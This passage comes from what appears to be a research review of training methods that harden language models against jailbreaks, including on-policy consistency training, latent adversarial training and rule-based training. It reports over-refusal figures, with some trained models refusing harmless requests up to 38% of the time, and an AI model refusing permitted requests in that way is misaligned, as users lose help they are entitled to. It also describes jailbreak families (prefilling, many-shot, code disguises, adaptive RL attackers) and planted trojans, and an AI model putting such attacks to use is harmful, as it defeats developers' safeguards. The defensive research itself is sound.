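BCT trains a model to copy a fixed reply, which it may simply memorize. Han, Fujimoto and colleagues (2026), in *On-Policy Consistency Training Improves LLM Safety with Minimal Capability Degradation*, instead let the model write its own reply to the wrapped request at each training step. A frozen copy of the original model, which sees only the bare request, then scores every token of that reply:

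$$\delta_t = \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid y_{<t},\ \text{wrapped}) - \log \pi_{\theta_0}(y_t \mid y_{<t},\ \text{bare})$$

Here $\pi$ is the probability of token $y_t$ given the prompt and the reply so far. Suppose the model begins its reply with "Sure", and it gives that word a probability of 60% while the frozen copy gives it only 1%. Then $\delta_t$ is $\ln 60$, about 4.1, and training pushes the model away from the word. This corrects mistakes the model actually makes, which change as it learns.

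Han and colleagues trained three models on 100 harmful requests in role-play and similar scenarios. Both methods stopped nearly all such prompts for new requests, so the researchers built a harder test by using reinforcement learning to train a separate attacking model against each defended model. Each attacker had eight sessions of five attempts on each of 83 other requests. The table shows, in percentages, how often the attackers succeeded, along with scores on GPQA, a test of graduate-level science questions, and on a set of math problems. Some of the attack figures for BCT differ elsewhere in the paper.

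| Model | Training | Successful attacks | GPQA | Math |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | None | 95.0 | 40.9 | 89.2 |
| Qwen3-4B | BCT | 16.9 | 39.4 | 87.6 |
| Qwen3-4B | On-policy | 0.0 | 43.4 | 88.6 |
| Qwen3-8B | None | 100.0 | 57.1 | 80.8 |
| Qwen3-8B | BCT | 12.0 | 16.7 | 57.4 |
| Qwen3-8B | On-policy | 1.2 | 37.9 | 59.2 |
| gpt-oss-20b | None | 94.0 | 62.6 | 90.6 |
| gpt-oss-20b | BCT | 0.0 | 3.5 | 6.8 |
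| gpt-oss-20b | On-policy | 0.0 | 57.6 | 88.4 |

On-policy training clearly protected the two Qwen models better against the attacker. BCT's perfect score on gpt-oss-20b means little, because the trained model can barely solve any problems and so can't give an attacker much useful help. But on-policy training also lowered Qwen3-8B's scores by 19 points on GPQA and 22 in math, which is more than a "minimal" loss.

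BCT's losses may also be partly due to its training settings. Han and colleagues used a learning rate ten times higher for BCT than for on-policy training, and made five to nine passes through the data, while Irpan and colleagues made one. BCT might have done less damage with a lower learning rate and fewer passes. On-policy training is slower, however, and its three jailbreak runs took about 16 hours in total, compared with about 20 minutes for BCT.

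All the training prompts were role-play or scenario attacks, and the attacking model started from examples of the same kind. The test therefore shows that an adaptive attacker has trouble succeeding with such attacks. It did not cover ciphers, optimized strings or long multi-turn conversations.

### Disturbing the model from within

Latent adversarial training, or LAT, doesn't need examples of attacks at all. An attack has to change a network's activations in order to change its output, so the trainer changes them directly. If $f$ is the network's early layers and $g$ the rest, ordinary adversarial training looks for a damaging change to the input, $g(f(x+\delta))$. Casper and colleagues put the change between the two parts:

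$$\min_{\theta}\ \sum_i\ \max_{\|\delta_i\|_p \le \epsilon} L\big(g_\theta(f_\theta(x_i)+\delta_i),\ y_i\big)$$

The symbols have the same meaning as in the min-max objective, and $\epsilon$ limits the size of the change. CAT does something similar at the first step of the computation, where it shifts a language model's embeddings. Activations deeper in the network represent more abstract features, and inputs that look very different may have similar effects there. A single internal change could therefore stand in for several kinds of attack, including unknown ones. But some internal changes correspond to no possible input, so part of the training may be wasted.

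Casper and colleagues compared LAT with ordinary adversarial training and with random internal changes on three tasks. For the first, they fine-tuned an image classifier on ImageNet for one pass and tested it on 18 attacks absent from training. LAT produced all the best trade-offs between accuracy on clean images and under the new attacks. Ordinary adversarial training left most saved versions of the classifier less robust to these attacks than before.

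That finding seems to conflict with the results of Kang and colleagues, whose networks became more robust to unseen attacks. Casper and colleagues point out that some of their own runs improved too. The length of training could also explain the difference. Kang and colleagues trained their networks for much longer than one pass. In experiments by Wang and colleagues, three passes of fine-tuning also often lowered robustness to other attacks.

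In the second task, a classifier had to spot descriptions of people being injured, and the unseen attacks were texts that people had written to fool it. LAT did best among the versions that balanced accuracy on ordinary and adversarial texts, but not among those that strongly favored one over the other.

The third task was to make Llama 2 7B forget how to produce harmful text. LAT matched or beat training with shifted embeddings, but Casper and colleagues didn't test the model against jailbreaks. They had also planted trojans, hidden triggers that make the model produce a preset response. With some settings, further training on clean data strengthened these trojans. This happened even with random internal changes, so training on old attacks can't fully explain it.

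LAT's main drawback in these experiments is the need to choose which layer to perturb. In early trials, perturbing the wrong layer gave worse results than ordinary adversarial training. Casper and colleagues picked layers that had done well in those trials, so if the trials included the unseen attacks, the final comparison slightly favors LAT.

### Latent training against jailbreaks

*Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs* (Sheshadri, Guo and colleagues, 2024) gave the internal attacker a more specific goal. The attacker looks for a change that makes a particular harmful reply more likely, rather than any change that makes the correct reply less likely. The model learns to refuse despite the change. The training requests contain no jailbreaks, so all the jailbreak families in the test are new to the model.

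The table gives attack success rates in percent for Llama 3 8B. In a prefilling attack, the attacker writes the beginning of the model's reply. A many-shot attack fills the prompt with examples of a chatbot complying with harmful requests, and here it also includes a GCG string.

| Training | PAIR | Prefilling | AutoPrompt | GCG | Many-shot |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 8.9 | 48.8 | 15.1 | 19.7 | 16.5 |
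| Refusal training | 14.3 | 13.5 | 1.0 | 3.9 | 3.3 |
| Refusal training with embedding attacks and LAT | 3.3 | 6.8 | 0.0 | 0.9 | 0.0 |

Refusal training on plain requests already stopped most of the attacks, as it did for Obidov's chatbots. It also raised PAIR's success rate by more than five percentage points, which may be negative transfer. But Sheshadri and colleagues estimate that in some cases most of the attacks their automated judge counted as successful had failed, so an increase of that size may come from judging errors.

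Adding internal attacks improved protection against all five families. The table doesn't show how much of the improvement came from the deeper layers, because there is no Llama 3 version that used embedding attacks alone. The extra computation was modest compared with R2D2, which trains on fresh GCG strings. On Llama 2, the combined method took nine times as many passes through the network as refusal training, while R2D2 took over 6,500 times as many.

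LAT protects less well when the attack hides the request in code. In *Target-free Latent Safety Alignment* (October 2026), Chen, Wang and colleagues retrained several models with Sheshadri's method and with a new one of their own. They scored the replies to each attack for harmfulness from 0 to 100. The last column shows the percentage of harmless but suspicious-looking requests that the model refused.

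| Model | Training | GCG | Other languages | Code | Harmless requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | None | 49.9 | 15.8 | 23.3 | 5.6 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Sheshadri's method | 6.9 | 6.4 | 19.9 | 21.5 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Chen's method | 1.3 | 3.7 | 6.3 | 12.5 |
| Llama 3 8B | None | 29.8 | 10.0 | 22.3 | 10.0 |
| Llama 3 8B | Sheshadri's method | 4.5 | 4.2 | 19.2 | 38.4 |
| Llama 3 8B | Chen's method | 2.2 | 3.5 | 8.3 | 19.5 |

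Sheshadri's method hardly helped against code attacks, which fits the earlier prediction that strengthening refusal does little when a disguise keeps the model from recognizing harm. Three other versions of LAT in the comparison hardly helped against them either. They also made Llama 3 refuse about three times as many harmless requests as before.

Chen and colleagues think that earlier versions train against too narrow a range of failures, because each step uses a single internal change. Their method learns many changes $v_1,\dots,v_K$ at an early layer and measures the average shift $c_k$ that each one causes at a later layer over a batch of harmful requests. It then chooses the changes that maximize

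$$\|C\|_* , \qquad C = [c_1,\dots,c_K]$$

The nuclear norm $\|C\|_*$ is the sum of the matrix's singular values. It increases as the shifts get longer or point in more varied directions. Two shifts of length 1 give a value of 2 if they are perpendicular, but only about 1.41 if they are identical. Without being given any jailbreaks, the method found changes that made the model comply in other languages, in role-play and in code.

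To test whether the benefit came from variety, Chen and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B with the 64 most dissimilar changes out of 512. The model was as robust as when trained with all 512, and more robust than with one targeted change. They conclude that variety matters and the number of changes doesn't. But they didn't test 64 similar changes, so any 64 might have been enough. The reported figures may also understate over-refusal, because the training data included harmless requests from the same collection as the test.

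The attacking model from Lifelong Safety Alignment was a harder test for LAT. Although it had trained only against its own defender, it succeeded on 39% of goals against a model with Sheshadri's training at first, and on 60% after its two rounds of practice. The same LAT model had completely stopped four of the five published attacks, including the Simple Adaptive Attack. Good results on unfamiliar but fixed attacks evidently don't guarantee protection against an attacker that keeps generating new wording.

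The same tests suggest that LAT's side effects can be easy to miss. Sheshadri and colleagues found only a small loss of general knowledge and almost no extra refusals. In the Lifelong Safety Alignment tests, the LAT model averaged 47% on a broader set of tasks, versus 56% for the defender after two rounds. Most of the gap came from one coding test and one instruction-following test. The LAT model did as well as the original defender on another coding test, so the way it formats its answers may explain part of the loss.

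### Training on written principles

A developer can also train a model on rules about what a reply may contain. These rules needn't mention any attack, so they aren't inherently biased toward past ones. Rules about how attackers disguise requests, like those Hu and Hooi's system writes after each successful jailbreak, can be as narrow as the attacks that prompted them.

The evidence that written rules help against unseen attacks is promising, but it doesn't isolate the rules' effect. Cao and colleagues' chatbot checks its planned answers against a safety policy. It resisted nearly all GCG attacks without training on any, but it had trained on many other jailbreaks. Anthropic's first-generation Constitutional Classifiers, which learned from examples based on written rules, still had gaps.

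Rules also can't help if a disguise such as a cipher keeps the model from recognizing the request. To find out what rules add, researchers could train one copy of a model on plain harmful requests and another on the same requests plus the rules, then test both on jailbreak families neither has seen. A third copy, trained on the plain requests and known jailbreaks, would show whether the rules prepare a model for new attacks better than known jailbreaks do.
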